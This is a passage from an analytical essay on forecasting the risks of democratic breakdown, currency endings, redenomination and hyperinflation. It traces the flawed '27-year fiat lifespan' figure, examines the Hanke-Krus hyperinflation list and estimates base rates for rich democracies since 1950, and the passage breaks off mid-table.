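Treisman's model estimates the chance that a country will cross a line between democracy and autocracy. A government can weaken courts, intimidate broadcasters and ignore the legislature for years without crossing that line, so the model would miss most of the harm that Mounk describes. The crossing is also hard to date when decline is gradual. Treisman puts Turkey's breakdown in 2014, while Brownlee and Miao put it two to four years later.

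The model's main inputs, such as income, the age of a democracy and its neighbours' scores, change slowly. Estimates based on them reflect how a typical country in that position has fared, and would be nearly the same for the United States in 2026 as in 2018, whatever its government had done in between. The exception is the previous year's democracy score, which responds to backsliding. In the V-Dem version, a fall of 0.1 in the electoral score multiplies the risk of breakdown by about 3.6.

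V-Dem lists the United States as a declining country, so its score must have fallen by at least 0.1. If everything else stayed the same, a fall of 0.1 would raise its yearly risk of breakdown from 0.07 percent to about 0.25 percent, and its 50-year risk from 3 percent to about 12 percent. The calculation is rough and assumes that the score never recovers. It also assumes that a 0.1 fall has the same effect in an old, rich democracy as in a young, poor one, although few old, rich democracies have ever fallen so far.

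Two ratings have already tested the model's estimates for the United States. In 2020 the Polity project rated the country below its cut-off for democracy, which the model gave a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening in any year. Treisman considers that rating inconsistent with Polity's own rules. He also estimated an extremely low chance that the United States would cease to be a liberal democracy on V-Dem's measure, and V-Dem recorded that change for 2025. Experts may have misjudged both cases, and neither is a change to autocracy. But if either rating is right, the model's estimates for milder declines were far too low, and a forecaster has reason to put the risk of full breakdown above the model's estimate.

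## How long currencies last, and where the 27-year figure comes from

A currency can end without a change of regime. France, Germany and Italy replaced theirs with euro notes and coins in 2002 and remained the same democracies. Sellers of gold and cryptocurrency nevertheless cite the lifespans of currencies as evidence that modern money is bound to fail. River, a company that sells bitcoin, writes in its post *The lifespan of fiat currencies* (2026), "The average fiat currency dies in 27 years." Fiat money is money its issuer does not promise to exchange for gold or silver.

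### How the number spread

In 2019 the Canadian finance writer J. P. Koning tried to find the study behind the 27-year figure and described the search on his blog, Moneyness. Cryptocurrency promoters had taken the claim from gold promoters. *The Average Life Expectancy For A Fiat Currency Is 27 Years* (2011), a post on Washington's Blog, was one of the claim's earliest and most cited appearances. It quoted Chris Mack, the head of an online marketplace for gold and collectibles, who cited a study of 775 fiat currencies by the website DollarDaze. Mack wrote that hyperinflation had ended 20 percent of them, war 21 percent, independence 12 percent and monetary reform 24 percent, while 23 percent were still in use. The post's anonymous author could not vouch for these figures but called the general idea correct.

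The study had disappeared from the DollarDaze site. Koning recovered it from an internet archive and found a 2009 article by the site's editor, Mike Hewitt. The financial site SafeHaven still carries a copy, and the bullion dealer BullionVault (2009) also published it. Hewitt listed 176 currencies in circulation and 599 that had ended, and gave the median lifespan of the ended ones as 15 years. Koning put the 599 into a spreadsheet and calculated a mean of 27 years. Mack's "average life expectancy" was therefore the mean lifespan of currencies that had ended.

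Later writers changed the figure's meaning again. SafeHaven's *Experience is the Teacher of Fools* gives 27 years as the average for all currencies, including those still in use. Navexa's *Welcome to the fiat currency graveyard* calls it a median instead of a mean, and says all the currencies no longer in use have "collapsed, failed and disappeared". The bullion dealer GoldBroker treats 27 years as the length of a cycle. The Bretton Woods system, which tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, lasted from 1944 to 1971, and the euro arrived in 1999. GoldBroker therefore expected the next international reform in about 2025 or 2026, but none has come.

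### What the list counts

Koning found four serious errors within a few minutes. Hewitt listed two historic Japanese coins, the gold oban and the silver momme, as introduced in 1904 and destroyed by hyperinflation in 1905, although both had existed for centuries. He listed the US greenback as ending in 1878, when the government tied it to gold again but kept issuing it. He recorded hyperinflation in the lira notes that British forces issued in Libya, but holders exchanged them for Libyan pounds in 1951 at the original rate of 480 to the pound. He also counted the dollars that the US government overprinted for use in Hawaii during the Second World War as destroyed by the war, but people in Hawaii later swapped them for ordinary dollars at no loss.

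All four errors reappear in Newhedge's *Demonetized Currencies List*, a database of 611 ended currencies that seems to build on Hewitt's. Its total also depends heavily on what counts as a currency. Sixty entries, almost a tenth, are notes of the American colonies and early states. Thirteen state dollars end in 1792, when Congress created the US dollar, so one law accounts for 13 endings. Some other entries are special marks that Nazi Germany used to control foreigners' accounts, or foreign-exchange certificates.

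The causes Newhedge lists are unreliable too. It attributes the end of the old Turkish lira in 2005 to hyperinflation, a term economists usually reserve for price rises of at least 50 percent a month, or almost 13,000 percent a year when compounded. Turkey's annual inflation peaked at about 110 percent. Newhedge gives the same cause for the Portuguese escudo, although Portugal replaced it with the euro.

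Many of these currencies were not fiat money either. Most governments tied their money to gold or silver, directly or through the dollar, until President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971. Deutsche Bank's *Fiat money, fifty and frail* (2021) dates the present system from that month. Governments had issued inconvertible paper money before, usually in wars. But a general fiat system has existed for only 55 years, so Hewitt's list can't show how long currencies last under it.

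### Putting the living currencies back

The mean of 27 years leaves out every currency still in use. This is the same mistake as averaging only the states that had ended in the invented example of ten states. Dividing the total years that all currencies, past and present, have been in use by the number that have ended corrects it.

The 599 ended currencies lasted about 16,200 years in total. Hewitt gives a median age of 39 years for the 176 still in use. If their mean age was also 39, they add about 6,900 years, and dividing the combined total by the 599 endings gives a mean life of 38 years. Their mean age was probably higher, because a few, such as the pound, are very old. A mean age of 50 would raise the result to 42 years. Numismatic News' *The Short Life of the Average Fiat (Paper) Currency* gives a similar mean life of 40 years, but credits it only to "some researchers".

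A mean life of 38 years implies that 2.6 percent of currencies end each year. The table divides that rate among Hewitt's causes.

| Cause | Endings | Share of all 775 | Yearly rate | Usual loss to holders at the changeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary union, dissolution or other reform | 184 | 24% | 0.8% | None, if they exchange in time |
| Independence | 94 | 12% | 0.4% | None |
| War | 165 | 21% | 0.7% | From none to everything |
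| Hyperinflation | 156 | 20% | 0.7% | Small, because most of the value has already gone |

Almost half of the endings are in the first two rows. The war row depends heavily on the Second World War, in which at least 95 currencies disappeared. The rates are only as accurate as the list, and adding them up would not give the risk for any particular country, because the causes apply to different countries at different times.

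### Redenomination

Redenomination means replacing a currency unit with a new one at a fixed ratio, usually to remove zeros. The political scientist Layna Mosley counted 60 redenominations by developing and formerly communist countries between 1960 and 2003 in *Dropping Zeros, Gaining Credibility* (2005). Her data cover 5,736 country-years, so the rate was about 1 percent a year, which implies a 41 percent chance over 50 years. The typical government removed three zeros. Brazil (six redenominations), Yugoslavia and its successor Serbia (five) and Argentina (four) account for a quarter of the total.

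Her survival model accounts for repeated redenominations by restarting the clock after each one and comparing only countries that have had the same number. Doubling the inflation rate raised the yearly risk of redenomination by about 70 percent, and being in an International Monetary Fund lending programme multiplied it by 2.6. The risk was less than half as high in the year after an election as at other times, although Mosley had expected new governments to redenominate early and blame their predecessors. She also estimated that each earlier redenomination multiplied the risk by six, but this is doubtful because the model compares only countries with equal numbers of redenominations, which leaves little variation for estimating that effect.

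Governments often remove zeros from a currency years after the high inflation that added them. Poland's worst inflation came in 1989 and 1990, but it redenominated in 1995. Romania waited about a decade. South Korea has had fairly low inflation for decades but still has a currency that trades at more than 1,000 to the dollar. The date of a redenomination is therefore a poor guide to when a monetary failure happened, and some failures never lead to a redenomination.

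Holders rarely lose anything in the exchange itself, except when governments use it to confiscate money by leaving people too little time to exchange it. Laos allowed one day in 1976, Nicaragua three days in 1988, and the Soviet Union three days in 1991.

Rich democracies also redenominate their currencies, but rarely. France removed two zeros in 1960, Finland in 1963 and Iceland in 1981. Three cases among about 20 countries since 1960 is a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent per country per year, and none of the three new currencies became worthless.

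### Bulgaria and Syria in 2026

How long a currency lasted is a poor guide to how much its holders lost when it ended. Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, after using its latest lev for about 26 and a half years. It converted leva at 1.95583 to the euro, the rate it had fixed since 1999. Someone with 1,955.83 leva therefore received 1,000 euros, the same amount as at the fixed rate in any of those years.

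Syria replaced every 100 old pounds with one new pound, and planned a 90-day period in which people could use both. A million old pounds became 10,000 new ones of equal value. But a million old pounds had bought about 20,000 US dollars before the civil war began in 2011, and less than 100 dollars by the end of 2025. The old pound had therefore lost more than 99 percent of its dollar value before it was replaced.

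Newhedge gives the old Syrian pound a life of 78 years, so by lifespan it looks almost three times as durable as the lev.

### Joining and leaving a currency union

Countries don't adopt the euro at a steady yearly rate, because their governments choose whether to join and must meet conditions first. Eleven countries adopted it in 1999, and ten more have done so since, at irregular intervals. Only six of the EU's 27 members still have their own currency, so few currencies remain for the euro to replace.

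Each country becomes independent only once, so including the 94 endings at independence in a forecast for Kenya, or for Japan, would overstate the risk. From 1919 until the 1960s, a currency board in London issued the East African shilling for several British territories. After independence, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania replaced it with their own shillings at par, and Koning points out that nobody lost money by the switch. The list has this as one ending and three new currencies. Such replacements are partly why living currencies look short-lived. Half of those in Hewitt's 2009 count had begun since about 1970, often because the country was new.

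A currency union can also break up, and the results for people holding the currency vary widely. When Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, the two new states had agreed to share its koruna for at least six months. They separated their currencies after less than six weeks, at one to one, and the Slovak koruna lost about a tenth of its value that July. The breakup of the ruble zone was much worse for holders. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the central banks of several new states kept lending in rubles, because each state gained from its own lending while the resulting inflation was spread across all of them. By Mosley's figures, prices rose by more than 4,700 percent in Ukraine in 1993 and by almost 5,000 percent in Armenia in 1994.

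The economist Andrew Rose found that almost seventy countries and territories left a currency union between the Second World War and the mid-2000s, while more than sixty stayed in one. If all of them were at risk for about 50 years, the exit rate was roughly 1.5 percent a year. Many of these countries and territories were colonies or former colonies, and he found no sharp economic change around the typical exit. That record is a poor guide to the euro, which no country has left. Euro members had 435 country-years of membership by the end of 2025, enough to make an exit rate above 0.7 percent a year unlikely. But they share a central bank and many of the same shocks, so the true upper limit is higher.

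### Dalio's count

Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, has popularized a similar claim. In a text reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, he writes that roughly 750 currencies have existed since 1700 and about 20 percent remain, all of which have lost value. His later *How Countries Go Broke* gives the same numbers for "currency/debt markets". In January 2026 he told an interviewer that 80 percent of the world's money had disappeared since 1750 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Ray Dalio on the $38 trillion national debt*).

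The count is plausible, since 23 percent of the 775 currencies on Hewitt's list survive. But the 80 percent is a share of currencies rather than of money, so a colonial shilling counts as much as the German mark. The 750 would also include the mark, the French franc and the Italian lira, whose holders converted them into euros.

The claim that every surviving currency has lost value is much better supported. By Mack's figures, the pound had lost 99.5 percent of its original value in silver over 317 years, an average of 1.7 percent a year. This is a real cost to someone who keeps banknotes for decades, but savers who earn interest may lose much less or nothing.

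In an earlier draft of *The Changing World Order*, Dalio (2020) estimated that big defaults or devaluations happen about once every 50 to 75 years. His American examples, Roosevelt's break with gold in 1933 and Nixon's in 1971, are 38 years apart.

### Whether dominant currencies last a century

A chart popular with investors shows the currencies of six powers that have been dominant in turn since 1450. It usually dates Portugal's dominance to 1450–1530, followed by Spain until 1640, the Netherlands until 1720, France until 1815, Britain until 1920 and the United States from 1921. The five completed periods average 94 years, and commentators conclude that the dollar's dominance is almost over.

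The chart doesn't measure how long currencies last. The pound still exists a century after its supposed end, and the Dutch guilder survived until 2002. Dominance didn't always end on the chart's dates either. Spanish silver dollars circulated widely in Asia and the Americas long after 1640 and were legal tender in the United States until 1857. A reserve currency is one that central banks hold in quantity, so the term hardly applies to the first two periods, when central banks barely existed.

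The historian of money Barry Eichengreen disputes the idea that the world has room for only one reserve currency at a time. Before 1914, central banks held French francs and German marks as well as pounds, and sterling made up less than half of their known foreign reserves. He and Marc Flandreau found that the dollar first overtook the pound in the mid-1920s, lost the lead after its devaluation in 1933, and regained it later, so the two currencies shared the role for decades. This also undermines Dalio's account, in which the dollar took the lead at the end of the Second World War. The dollar's reign is 105 years old according to the chart, about 100 if it began when Eichengreen and Flandreau found the dollar first overtook the pound, and 81 if it began in 1945.

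Even if the chart's dates were right, we could infer little about the dollar from five earlier endings. If the hazard is constant, a mean of 94 years implies a 10 percent chance that the dollar loses its lead within 10 years and a 41 percent chance within 50, but the 95 percent interval for that mean runs from 46 to 290 years. The chart's periods are suspiciously even, at 80 to 110 years each, but whoever drew it chose when they began and ended, as Glubb did with his empires.

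Eichengreen's later work with two economists at the International Monetary Fund suggests what a decline might look like. The dollar's share of central banks' reserves fell from 71 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2021. About a quarter of that shift went to the Chinese renminbi and most of the rest to smaller currencies, such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. No single currency replaced the dollar, and people could still spend the dollars they held.

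## Hyperinflation and other losses to holders of money

People can lose most of their savings even if their currency survives. The most extreme losses come from hyperinflation. The usual threshold, which the economist Phillip Cagan set in 1956, is a price rise of 50 percent a month, which compounds to about 12,875 percent a year.

### The Hanke-Krus table

Steve Hanke and Nicholas Krus compiled the standard list of hyperinflations in *World Hyperinflations* (2012). They recalculated the figures for every alleged case and accepted 56. Under the rules in *Venezuela Enters the Record Book* (Hanke and Bushnell 2016), inflation must stay at or above 50 percent a month for at least 30 consecutive days, and the evidence must be good enough for other researchers to reproduce the estimate. A country that crosses the threshold again after 12 months or more below it has a second entry in *The Hyperinflation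 Table*. Hanke and Krus left out North Korea, where they estimated that inflation peaked at 348 percent a month in early 2010, because the only reliable prices they had were for rice.

The list of hyperinflations had 57 episodes when Venezuela joined it in 2016 and 58 after Zimbabwe's second episode in 2017 (Hanke and Bostrom 2017, *Zimbabwe Hyperinflates, Again*). Lebanon became the 62nd in July 2020 (Eurasia Review, *Prof. Steve Hanke On Lebanon's Current Economic Policies*), and *On Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Saade 2025) brought the total to 71. Only four or five of the 15 additions since 2012 were new events. The rest were older episodes for which researchers later found records, and there are probably more to be found. One of these older episodes was in the Łódź ghetto, where prices rose by 321 percent in February 1944 (Hanke and Blustein 2025, *A Note on the Lódz Ghetto Hyperinflation*).

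Governments in trouble often stop publishing price statistics, so Hanke's team estimates inflation from the black-market price of a dollar:

1 + local inflation = (1 + US inflation) × (price of a dollar now ÷ its price a month ago)

On 3 November 2016 a dollar cost 1,682 Venezuelan bolívars, up from about 1,085 a month earlier. US prices had risen 0.125 percent, so the formula gives Venezuelan inflation of 55.3 percent for the month.

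Prices in Germany in the 1920s followed the exchange rate almost one for one, which supports using exchange rates to estimate inflation in long hyperinflations. The method can mislead after a single devaluation. In January 1994 the African countries that share the CFA franc halved its value against the French franc. Hanke and Saade recorded inflation of about 101 percent a month, but consumer prices in those countries rose by only about a third over the whole year.

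### Where the episodes cluster

The table below sorts the 57 episodes on the 2016 list and 13 that Hanke and his colleagues added later.

| Setting | Years | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| French Revolution | 1795–96 | 1 |
| Aftermath of the First World War | 1920–24 | 7 |
| Second World War and its aftermath, including the Chinese civil war | 1940–49 | 12 |
| Break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia | 1992–96 | 24 |
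| Everything else | 1973–2020 | 26 |

Conversable Economist's *A Systematic List of Hyperinflations* (2012) pointed out that the nineteenth century had no hyperinflations. That count depends on the threshold used. Prices in the Confederate states rose by about 40 percent in March 1864, near the end of the American Civil War, which was ruinous but below the threshold for hyperinflation.

Fourteen of the 24 episodes in the 1990s cluster began in January 1992, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 14. Russia freed most of its prices that month, and the other former Soviet republics still used the ruble. Planners had kept prices low for decades, so households had piled up money they couldn't spend, and prices jumped when the controls ended. Nine of the 14 episodes lasted only one or two months.

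Hyperinflations also vary enormously in severity. Lithuanian prices rose by 54 percent in January 1992, while Hungarian prices doubled every 15 hours in July 1946.

### How a deficit turns into hyperinflation

Hyperinflation usually begins with a government that spends far more than it collects in taxes and can't borrow the difference. It covers the gap with new money, often by selling its debt to the central bank. The extra money pushes up prices, so everyone who holds the currency loses purchasing power to the government. Economists call this an inflation tax. When inflation is steady,

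monthly growth of the money supply = monthly deficit ÷ value of the money people hold

Suppose the deficit is worth 10 million loaves of bread a month and people hold money worth 200 million loaves. The government must then increase the money supply by 5 percent a month, and prices will rise at about the same rate. Because their money is losing value, people hold less of it, spending their wages immediately or buying foreign currency. If the value of the money they hold falls to 50 million loaves, the same deficit requires 20 percent more money each month, and at 20 million loaves it requires 50 percent.

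Inflation also widens the deficit, because people pay taxes some time after the government assesses them. With a two-month delay, inflation of 5 percent a month reduces the real value of taxes by 9 percent, and inflation of 50 percent a month reduces it by 56 percent. The economist Peter Bernholz calls this effect Tanzi's law, according to *Review of Monetary Regimes and Inflation* (Bagus 2017).

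Bernholz and Kugler (2009) note in *The Success of Currency Reforms to End Great Inflations* that governments did not always raise much more revenue by creating money before a hyperinflation began. Some economists therefore think that inflation can speed up because people expect it to, even when the deficit has not changed much.

### Germany in 1923

After the First World War, Germany owed reparations whose size remained uncertain for years. French troops occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region, in January 1923, and the German government backed passive resistance there. The occupation and delays in collecting taxes reduced the government's revenue.

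*The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent 1982) gives figures that show the flight from the German mark. Between January 1922 and July 1923, the quantity of banknotes rose 378-fold and wholesale prices rose 2,038-fold, so the total purchasing power of the notes in circulation fell by more than 80 percent. By October 1923 the government was paying for virtually all its spending with new notes, and prices were doubling every 3.7 days. At the end of that month, more than 99 percent of the notes in circulation were less than 30 days old. The foreign currency circulating in Germany was worth at least as much as all the central bank's notes.

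A decree of 15 October 1923 created a new German currency, the rentenmark, worth one trillion paper marks. It capped the total issue at 3.2 billion rentenmarks, of which the government could borrow no more than 1.2 billion. When the government secretly asked for more that winter, the new bank that issued the currency refused. Prices stopped rising in late November. The government dismissed a quarter of its employees, and its ordinary budget moved from a deficit of 335 million gold marks in December to a surplus of 124 million in January.

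Sargent thinks that the new currency unit was cosmetic and that prices stabilised because people could see that the government would no longer pay its bills with new money. Bernholz gives more weight to psychology and, in Bagus's account, cites the rentenmark as proof that a government can end a hyperinflation by making people believe in a change of policy that has not happened. The dates fit both views, because prices stabilised before the budget did. But if the January budget had shown another large deficit, the belief might not have lasted.

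Anyone who put 100,000 marks, then a small fortune, in a German bank in 1914 ended up with a claim worth one ten-millionth of a rentenmark. A 1925 law restored a fraction of the value of some savings and mortgages. German democracy lasted almost ten years after the hyperinflation.

### Which monetary systems allow it, and what ends it

Rulers who used gold and silver coins could cause inflation by reducing the coins' gold or silver content. According to a description of Bernholz's book, the fourth-century Roman Empire had the highest inflation of this kind, but modern hyperinflations, all of which happened under fiat money, have been far higher.

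In *Monetary Regimes and Inflation*, Bernholz surveyed 30 hyperinflations and attributed all of them to huge budget deficits. He found that deficits above 40 percent of government spending led to high inflation or hyperinflation. This threshold is a poor warning sign on its own because he derived it from countries that had already suffered severe inflation. The US deficit was almost 70 percent of federal spending in 1943 and 48 percent in 2020, and neither led to hyperinflation. During the war, the government sold most of its debt to willing savers and banks, and controlled prices. The risk of hyperinflation depends on how much of the deficit the central bank ends up financing and whether people expect that to continue.

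Bernholz and Kugler compared 34 attempts to end very high inflation. Success was more likely with an independent central bank, by which they mean one that the law forbids to finance the government beyond narrow limits, and with a credible fixed exchange rate. Inflation was below 25 percent the following year in seven of the eight reforms that had both features, but in only three of the other 26. Foreign loans made no clear difference, and reform was harder in countries that were leaving central planning.

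Governments strong enough to adopt both measures may have been more likely to succeed even without them. The League of Nations supervised the finances of Austria and Hungary in the 1920s. The central banks of Armenia and Tajikistan were legally independent in the 1990s, but Bernholz and Kugler doubt that they were independent in practice.

A successful currency reform protects only the new money. Bagus reports Bernholz's finding that pensioners usually lost in hyperinflations while wage earners often gained. Houses and shares protected their owners imperfectly because their prices fell relative to other prices.

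### The yearly risk

Of the 71 hyperinflation episodes on the latest list, 70 began after 1900. Recognised states have existed for about 14,800 country-years since then, so the rate is roughly 0.5 percent a year, or a 21 percent chance for a given state over 50 years. Counting the 14 episodes of January 1992 as one would lower the 50-year figure to about 18 percent. These figures are approximate because the list doesn't correspond exactly to recognised states. It includes places that were not states, such as the Łódź ghetto, and counts the whole CFA franc zone as one case.

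The average doesn't show the large difference between peaceful countries and those damaged by war or break-up. Seventeen of the episodes were in countries that had a functioning state, had existed for at least five years, and had not had a war on their territory in the previous five years.

| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Authorities kept creating money to cover deficits or bank losses | Bolivia 1984, Zambia 1984 and 1988, Argentina 1989, Brazil 1989, Zimbabwe 2007 and 2017, Venezuela 2016 and 2020, Lebanon 2020 |
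| Country was leaving central planning | Yugoslavia 1989, Poland 1989, Bulgaria 1991 and 1997 |
| Prices or the exchange rate jumped for about a month | Chile 1973, CFA franc zone 1994, Belarus 2011 |

Some exclusions are debatable. Peru had two episodes, in 1988 and 1990, while fighting the Shining Path insurgency, and Suriname had two soon after its civil war ended in 1992. Adding these four would bring the total to 21. However, Belarus barely passed the threshold, peaking at 52.4 percent a month. Mises Wire's *New Entries in the History of Hyperinflation* describes the Belarusian and CFA episodes as brief and caused by bad policy that governments soon corrected.

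If about three-quarters of all country-years since 1900 meet the same conditions, the 17 episodes imply a rate of 0.15 percent a year, or 7 percent over 50 years. For the remaining countries the rate is about 1.4 percent a year, or about 50 percent over 50 years. But all 17 episodes happened after August 1971, when the dollar's last link to gold ended. Counting only the years since then raises the rate for peaceful countries to 0.24 percent a year, or 11 percent over 50 years. This higher rate is a better guide to the present monetary system.

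None of the 17 hyperinflations was in a rich democracy. Bolivia, Argentina and Brazil were democracies, but each had left military rule less than six years before. If the 20 countries that were rich democracies in 1960 had faced the 0.24 percent annual rate since 1972, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that all of them avoided hyperinflation. Their record is therefore only modest evidence that they are safer than other peaceful countries. The better evidence is that their central banks rarely finance deficits on the scale seen in hyperinflations and that their governments can borrow in their own currencies.

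Hyperinflation can also return. Venezuela's first episode had lasted 27 months by January 2019, according to Conversable Economist, and a second began in 2020. Tully (2026) reported in *Venezuela, sick with hyperinflation, engages the ‘money doctor’ Steve Hanke* that the country had turned to Hanke for help replacing the bolívar with the dollar.

### Losses that never reach the threshold

Much lower inflation can still destroy savings. Accountants call an economy "hyperinflationary" and apply special rules when prices have roughly doubled in three years, which takes only 26 percent inflation a year. Company reports therefore use the word for far milder cases than Hanke does. The accounting test can be hard to apply. PwC's *Hyperinflationary economies as at June 2026* (2026) lists seven countries without consistent and reliable inflation data, including Bolivia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe.

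*This Time Is Different* (2009), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, defines an inflation crisis as a year with inflation above 20 percent. Of the 66 countries it covers, only New Zealand and Panama had never had such a year. Japan passed 20 percent in 1974, Britain in 1975 and Italy in 1980, and Iceland did so repeatedly, reaching 84 percent in 1983. Four of 20 rich democracies having a crisis since 1960 implies a risk for each country of about 0.3 percent a year, or 14 percent over 50 years. But all four crises came within a decade of the 1973 oil shock, so the true risk depends on how often such shocks occur. Britain's 24 percent inflation in 1975 reduced the value of cash by about a fifth in one year.

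Governments can also default on debts to their own citizens. Reinhart and Rogoff found about 70 open defaults on domestic debt since 1800, compared with about 250 on foreign debt, and warned that historians had often overlooked the domestic ones. If the 66 countries in their data had been independent for about 9,000 years in total, the domestic default rate was about 0.8 percent a year per country, or roughly a one in three chance of at least one default over 50 years.

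Some of these defaults were forced conversions. In 2002 Argentina's government turned dollar bank deposits into pesos at 1.4 to the dollar. By the middle of that year a dollar cost more than 3.5 pesos, so depositors had lost about 60 percent of the dollar value of their deposits.

Currency reforms have taken even more from holders of money. West Germany replaced the reichsmark with the Deutsche mark in June 1948. Wages and rents converted at one to one, as did the first 60 reichsmarks each person exchanged, but savers eventually received only 6.50 new marks for every 100 in the bank, a loss of 93.5 percent. The reform is not on Hanke's list of hyperinflations because price controls had kept official prices from rising. The Soviet Union had carried out a similar reform six months earlier. People received one new ruble for every ten old ones in cash, while savings-bank deposits of up to 3,000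 rubles kept their full value.

People can lose savings held in a stable currency, as investors in Greek bonds and depositors in Cypriot banks did in 2012 and 2013 while euro banknotes kept their value. In March 2012 Greece made private investors exchange about €200 billion of its bonds for new ones with a face value 53.5 percent lower, later repayment and low interest. Jeromin Zettelmeyer, Christoph Trebesch and Mitu Gulati estimated the investors' total loss at 59 to 65 percent. A year later, two large banks failed in Cyprus. Bank of Cyprus converted 47.5 percent of each depositor's balance above €100,000 into its own shares, and depositors at Laiki Bank lost nearly everything above that limit. The first rescue plan would have taxed smaller, insured deposits as well, but parliament rejected it.

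### What dollars and pounds have lost since 1950

US consumer prices are about 14 times as high as in 1950, and British prices are more than 35 times as high. A dollar note kept since then has lost about 93 percent of its purchasing power and a pound note about 97 percent, although neither country has had a hyperinflation, a redenomination or a change of currency. Inflation averaged only about 3.5 percent a year in the United States and 4.8 percent in Britain.

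Interest made up for much of this loss. US Treasury bills have paid slightly more than inflation on average since 1950, before tax. The people who lost most held cash, kept money in accounts that paid little, or bought long-term bonds before inflation rose unexpectedly, as happened to British and American bondholders in the 1970s.

Cash lost value again after the pandemic, though on a smaller scale. Between December 2020 and December 2023, prices rose by almost 18 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Britain, so cash lost 15 and 17 percent of its value. US inflation was again above 4 percent in mid-2026, a three-year high (Mann 2026, *US Inflation Tops 4% as Zimbabwe Cools From Near 96%*). Even at the 2 percent annual inflation that both central banks target, cash would lose 63 percent of its value over 50 years.

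### Views on the dollar's future

In *Our Dollar, Your Problem* (2025), Rogoff argues that the dollar's dominance peaked around 2015 and that its share of world finance will keep shrinking. He expects the euro and the renminbi to gain ground in official use and cryptocurrencies to replace some dollars in the underground economy. He does not expect the dollar to disappear or to lose first place soon.

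Rogoff's main concern is American debt. Foreign demand for dollars has let the government borrow cheaply, and he thinks politicians wrongly assumed that very low interest rates would last. As rates rise and demand weakens, interest takes up more of the budget, and presidents have more reason to press the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep rates low. He thinks another serious bout of inflation is likely. This would amount to a partial default, because the government would repay its debts in dollars that buy less.

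Other economists think the dollar is more secure because its rivals have serious weaknesses. Eswar Prasad of Cornell University has long argued that investors who distrust American policy have nowhere better to put very large sums. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, and the euro area has no common government bond on the scale of US Treasury debt. On this view, the dollar could keep its lead for decades even if Americans manage it badly. That lead would not protect savers, because a currency can dominate world trade and still lose value, as the dollar did in the 1970s.

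Both views are compatible with a very low risk of hyperinflation. In the 2025 fiscal year the US government borrowed about a quarter of what it spent, well below Bernholz's 40 percent, and it borrowed from investors rather than relying on new money. Rogoff's scenario is closer to the years after 2020. Five extra percentage points of inflation a year for three years would cost holders of cash about 14 percent of its value. Holders of long-term bonds would probably lose more, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

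## Whether the stability of rich democracies since 1950 can be expected to last

Rich democracies have avoided hyperinflation since 1950, and the usual claim is that none of them has been conquered or had a democratic breakdown either. The claim covers about twenty countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany (now Germany), Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is about their states and regimes, since many of them have replaced a constitution or a currency in that time.

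The start of the record depends on the definition of democracy. Switzerland denied women a vote in national elections until 1971, and southern American states kept most Black citizens from voting until the mid-1960s. Japan was under foreign occupation until 1952 and Austria until 1955. Starting the count later for these countries would remove a few dozen country-years from a total of about 1,500, which matters less than the choice of what counts as a breakdown.

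### France in 1958 and Greece in 1967

France came closest to a breakdown. Its Fourth Republic, founded in 1946, had more than 20 governments in 12 years and was fighting to keep Algeria. On 13 May 1958, settlers and soldiers who feared that Paris would negotiate with the Algerian independence movement seized government offices in Algiers. General Jacques Massu headed a committee that demanded a new government in Paris, and the army's commander in Algeria soon called for Charles de Gaulle. Paratroopers from Algeria took over Corsica on 24 May, and officers planned a landing near Paris.

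The prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, resigned, and President René Coty told parliament that he would resign too unless it accepted de Gaulle. On 1 June the National Assembly voted de Gaulle in by 329 to 224. It then gave him six months of emergency powers and the authority to draft a constitution, which about 80 percent of voters approved in September.

The transfer of power was legal, but deputies voted under the threat of an invasion by their own army. France held competitive elections that November, and de Gaulle resigned in 1969 after losing a referendum, so most lists of regimes count France as an unbroken democracy. The Polity project, however, cut France's score from 10 to 5 and left it there until 1969. A score of 5 is one point below the usual cut-off for a democracy, so by this measure one of the twenty did break down.

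Greek democracy clearly broke down on 21 April 1967, when a group of colonels seized power five weeks before an election. They and their allies ruled until 1974. Greece does not contradict the claim because it was not rich. In 1960 its income per head was 43 percent of France's, according to *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita*, which compiles the estimates of Maddison and his successors. But Japan's income was only about a quarter higher than Greece's that year, so only a narrow range of income cutoffs would include Japan and exclude Greece. The list of rich democracies also omits Spain, which was a dictatorship in 1960, and therefore leaves out the night in February 1981 when Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint.

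If we count France as a breakdown, the rate is one breakdown in 1,500 country-years, or a 3 percent chance per country over 50 years. Adding Greece makes it two in 1,575, or 6 percent over 50 years, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval is 20 percent.

### What an absence of endings proves

Suppose that neither case counts and that every country has the same yearly risk. As with coups, a record with no endings gives only an upper limit on that risk. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 3 ÷ n a year after n country-years without an event. For 1,500 country-years, that is 0.2 percent a year, or about 10 percent over 50 years.

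That calculation treats the twenty countries as twenty separate tests. If the same conditions protected all of them, such as American power and a growing world economy, a stable year in Denmark adds no evidence beyond a stable year in Norway, and the record amounts to a single run of 75 years. The upper limit then rises to 4 percent a year, or 87 percent over 50 years, which barely narrows the range of possible risk.

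An upper limit is also a poor best guess. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened:

yearly risk = (endings + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

It assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible. After n years without an ending, the chance of another m years without one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The table shows the results of both rules for one country over the next 50 years. The middle row is calculated as if the twenty countries were five independent groups.

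| How the twenty countries are related | Independent years | Upper limit, yearly | Upper limit, 50 years | Laplace, yearly | Laplace, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1,500 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.07% | 3% |
| Five independent groups | 375 | 0.8% | 33% | 0.27% | 12% |
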